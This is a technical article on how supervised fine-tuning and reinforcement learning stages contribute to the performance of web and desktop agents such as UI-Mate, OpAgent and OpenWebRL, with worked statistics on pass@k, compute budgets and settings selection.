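Some agents' scores can't be divided by training stage. Tencent trained *UI-Mate*, a desktop agent built on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. It scores 77.0% on OSWorld-Verified and 66.2% on WindowsAgentArena, a benchmark of Windows tasks. On OSWorkerBench, Tencent's own set of 100 long office tasks, it fully completes 41.0%, compared with 23.3% for Qwen3.6-27B, and its average partial completion is 76.9%, compared with 52.4%. Tencent also used the results of the agent's attempts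 to decide which tasks and environments to create next, so the data for one stage depended partly on what the agent had done before.

On 33 of the OSWorkerBench tasks, Tencent gave the trained UI-Mate agent a written workflow based on another agent's successful attempt at the same task. Full completion rose from 17.2% to 35.4%, a gain of 18.2 points, compared with 17.7 points from all of UI-Mate's training on the full benchmark.

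The two gains aren't strictly comparable, because a workflow for the same task reveals much of the solution, and Tencent had trained the agent to follow such workflows. Still, the agent must often have failed at tasks it could carry out once it was given the procedure. For a company that repeats the same few tasks, recording each one once may be a cheaper first step than more training.

### OpAgent's two scores

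*OpAgent* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports two success rates on WebArena for a web agent from the Chinese company Ant Group. A single model scores 38.1% after reinforcement learning, while a system with separate modules for planning, locating elements on the page, checking for mistakes and summarising scores 71.6%. The 33.5-point difference reflects how the system works during a task as well as any training, though readers could easily credit it to a training stage alone.

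The 38.1% is also a five-attempt score, where a task is counted as done if any attempt succeeds. The single-attempt rate could be anywhere from 9%, if all tasks were equally hard and attempts were independent, to 38%, if the model always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on the rest. The score therefore can't be compared with WebAgent-R1's single-attempt results.

OpAgent's training differs from that of the other agents in several ways. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned a vision-language model on public datasets for three skills: predicting what a control will do, choosing an action, and finding an element on the screen. The datasets range from a few thousand examples to about a million, so they gave each example from a dataset of size *n* a weight proportional to

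(1 − β) / (1 − βⁿ), with β = 1 − 10⁻ᵏ

The setting *k* controls how strongly this favours small datasets. With *k* = 5, an example from a dataset of 3,000 counts about 34 times as much as one from a dataset of a million, so the larger dataset has about ten times the total influence of the smaller one instead of 333 times.

The model then learned with GRPO on live websites and on a self-hosted copy of WebArena. A judge scored each attempt for task completion, accuracy of clicks and efficiency, and the software discarded attempts that ended at a login wall or with a network failure. Rules also checked individual steps and subtracted reward if an action failed to run, changed nothing on the screen, or made no progress according to a model. The rules never added reward, so the agent couldn't earn it just by clicking on more things. Since the training environments included WebArena's own sites,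 OpAgent's WebArena scores are weaker evidence of how it performs on unfamiliar sites than scores on held-out sites would be.

### Why the gains don't simply add up

The contribution of a stage also depends on what comes before and after it, as the results for OpenWebRL's smaller agent show when set side by side:

| OpenWebRL, 4B, Online-Mind2Web | No reinforcement learning | With reinforcement learning |
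|---|---|---|
| No supervised fine-tuning | 32% | about 57% |
| With supervised fine-tuning | 47% | 67% |

Supervised fine-tuning alone adds 15 points to the success rate, and reinforcement learning alone adds 25. Each adds about five points less when reinforcement learning follows fine-tuning, presumably because the agent can learn some of the same things, such as the action format, from either stage.

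In WebAgent-R1, reinforcement learning raised a 3-billion-parameter model's success rate by 14 points after supervised fine-tuning, but didn't raise it without that fine-tuning. Someone who compared only the scores before and after reinforcement learning would attribute all 14 points to it, even though the gain also depended on fine-tuning.

A developer can better judge whether to keep a stage by leaving it out, running everything that follows and comparing the final models than by looking at the gain measured mid-pipeline. By that test, the 412 demonstrations in OpenWebRL added about ten points.

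### Dividing compute between imitation and reinforcement learning

In *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent*, Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger controlled test of when to switch from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on successful attempts by a teacher model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. At regular intervals they saved a checkpoint and started a separate GRPO run from it. The runs therefore used the same demonstrations but differed in the amount of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning.

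The compute for each run is the number of arithmetic operations used to generate attempts and train the student, including the teacher's failed attempts in the case of supervised fine-tuning. The work needed to generate a token is roughly proportional to a model's size, so an attempt by the teacher takes almost nine times as much compute as an equally long one by the student. If the teacher succeeds half the time, each demonstration needs two attempts on average, which take as much compute as about 17 student attempts.

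The agents read text versions of web pages. Their tasks came from MiniWoB++, where a good attempt takes two to five steps, and from WorkArena, a set of office tasks that take three to ten. Vattikonda and colleagues tested the agents on new versions of the training tasks and on entirely new tasks.

On both benchmarks, supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning did better than either alone. On MiniWoB++, the combination matched the best score of supervised fine-tuning alone with 55% of the computation.

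Switching from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning worked best early in fine-tuning, but not right at the start, which is consistent with what OpenWebRL, WebAgent-R1 and ComputerRL report.

The 55% figure describes well-tuned training. Vattikonda and colleagues averaged the best two of ten reinforcement learning trials to make the comparison fairer, because the supervised run was also from the top tenth of their trials. If such trials have a standard deviation of three points, the best two will average almost four points above the mean, so a developer who can do only one run should expect a lower score.

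Counting only arithmetic also leaves out the time browsers spend loading pages and the price of a judge. Both are small for MiniWoB++ but can be large on the live web. OpenWebRL, for example, collected about 54,000 attempts for reinforcement learning, far more than it needed for its demonstrations. Including page-loading time and the judge's price could therefore justify longer imitation training than the study suggests.

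### Settings that depend on the starting point

Vattikonda and colleagues tried 1,370 combinations of ten training settings, such as the learning rate and the randomness in choosing actions. Repeating every combination several times would have taken too much compute, so they drew 1,000 random samples of the runs, with replacement, and noted which settings the best run in each sample had used. A setting that appears in the best run of most samples is probably a good choice rather than part of one lucky run.

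They also corrected for how often they had tried each value. Suppose two learning rates work equally well, but 300 runs used one and 100 used the other. The best run would then have about a 75% chance of using the more common rate. Weighting each run by one divided by the size of its group brings this close to 50%.

The right amount of randomness mattered throughout, and dropping groups of attempts that all earned the same reward consistently helped. The effects of other choices depended on how much supervised fine-tuning came first. Selecting tasks of medium difficulty and showing the agent error messages both helped after little fine-tuning but could do harm after more. Error messages are probably more useful to a weak agent because it often issues invalid actions and needs to know why they failed, whereas a fine-tuned agent seldom issues them. Whether it helped to divide advantages by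 the standard deviation, as standard GRPO does, also depended on the amount of fine-tuning.

The choice of reinforcement learning settings complicates every comparison between stages. If a developer tunes them for a lightly fine-tuned model and then applies them to a heavily fine-tuned one, the second model may gain less because the settings don't suit it. That could be part of why OpenWebRL's agent gained less from reinforcement learning when it had first been trained on more demonstrations.

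### Rejection sampling and reinforcement learning on the same tasks

A fair comparison between rejection sampling and reinforcement learning would use the same starting model, tasks, success check and number of attempts. On the live web, the number of attempts is a better measure of resource use than GPU time, since browsers and judges are often the main limit.

Bai and colleagues' AsyncWebRL comes fairly close to isolating the value of learning from failed attempts. GRPO, which learns from both successes and failures, beat learning only from successes by 6.1 points. With 1,167 test tasks, that lead is about three standard errors. This is reasonably good evidence that failed attempts are worth learning from, though the successes-only result comes from one run.

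In He and colleagues' experiments, repeated rejection sampling raised success rates by an average of 6.9 points across two model sizes and three benchmarks, while PRO-CUA raised them by 14.5. Rejection sampling therefore achieved almost half of PRO-CUA's gain, but the proportion ranged from 15% to 92% depending on the model and benchmark. PRO-CUA also used a model to grade every proposed action, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning from failures.

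Whether GRPO or rejection sampling works better may depend on the model, the settings and how often the tasks repeat. Vattikonda and colleagues used GRPO with Llama but switched to rejection sampling for Qwen2.5-7B because it was more stable. In OpenWebRL's comparison, however, the performance of the agent trained only on successes collapsed. Rejection sampling is simpler to run, so a developer can try a round of it first, then run GRPO from the same original checkpoint with the same number of attempts to compare the two.

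### New abilities or greater reliability

A higher single-attempt score can mean that the agent now does tasks it could never do before, or that it does familiar tasks more consistently. Repeated attempts help to separate the two. Consider an invented set of 100 tasks. Before training, the agent has a 90% success rate on 40 of them, 10% on another 40, and 0% on the remaining 20. Three kinds of training could each raise its single-attempt score from 40% to 62%:

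- **More reliable:** The success rates become 95% and 60%, and the last 20 tasks remain impossible.
- **New abilities:** The rates become 95% and 35%, and the agent now completes the last 20 tasks half the time.
- **Narrower:** The agent always completes 62 tasks and never completes the other 38.

| | One attempt | At least once in 4 | At least once in 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 54% | 80% |
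| More reliable | 62% | 79% | 80% |
| New abilities | 62% | 92% | 100% |
| Narrower | 62% | 62% | 62% |

The four-attempt success rate rises whether the agent gains new abilities or only becomes more reliable. With 64 attempts, the more reliable agent only matches the original model's 80%, while the agent with new abilities reaches 100%. The narrower agent scores below the original model at 64 attempts, even though its four-attempt rate rose.

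The four-attempt results for OpenWebRL show that its agent improved on tasks the fine-tuned model rarely completed. Four attempts are too few to show that the fine-tuned model could never complete them, because a model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt fails all four 81% of the time.

A stricter test needs many more attempts and a very accurate check. A developer needs 299 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success on a task with a 1% success rate. But a judge that wrongly accepts 1% of failures also has a 95% chance of accepting at least one of 299 attempts at an impossible task. Large numbers of attempts are therefore informative only when a program can verify the result or a person reviews the apparent successes.

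Testing the new model only on tasks that the old model failed four times exaggerates the improvement, because the old model failed some of them by chance. If a model has a 10% chance of completing each of 40 tasks, it will fail about 26 of them four times in a row. With four more attempts at each of those 26, the same model would complete about nine at least once. The developer should run the old model again on the selected tasks and compare the new model with that second result.

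The distinction between gaining a new ability and using an existing one more reliably is less clear on long tasks. Suppose a task requires the agent to set a date, apply a filter and carry a price over to another site, and that it succeeds at each part 20% of the time, independently of the others. It then completes the whole task in only 0.8% of attempts, so it appears unable to do it. If practice on other tasks raises its success rate on each part to 80%, it completes the whole task 51% of the time, even though it could already do each part some of the time.

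A small improvement in per-step accuracy could explain the large gain on Odysseys. If a typical task took 60 steps and every step had to succeed, MolmoWeb2-9B's rise from 3.7% to 38.5% would require per-step accuracy to increase only from 94.7% to 98.4%. A user might see a new ability, but the model would have become more reliable at each step.

Whether an agent succeeds rarely or never still matters when a developer chooses what to do next. If the agent completes a task once in 20 attempts, it can learn from that success through either GRPO or rejection sampling. If it never completes the task, it can improve on it only through what it learns elsewhere. A few demonstrations of the missing step, or easier tasks that require the same step, will then probably help more than thousands of further attempts.
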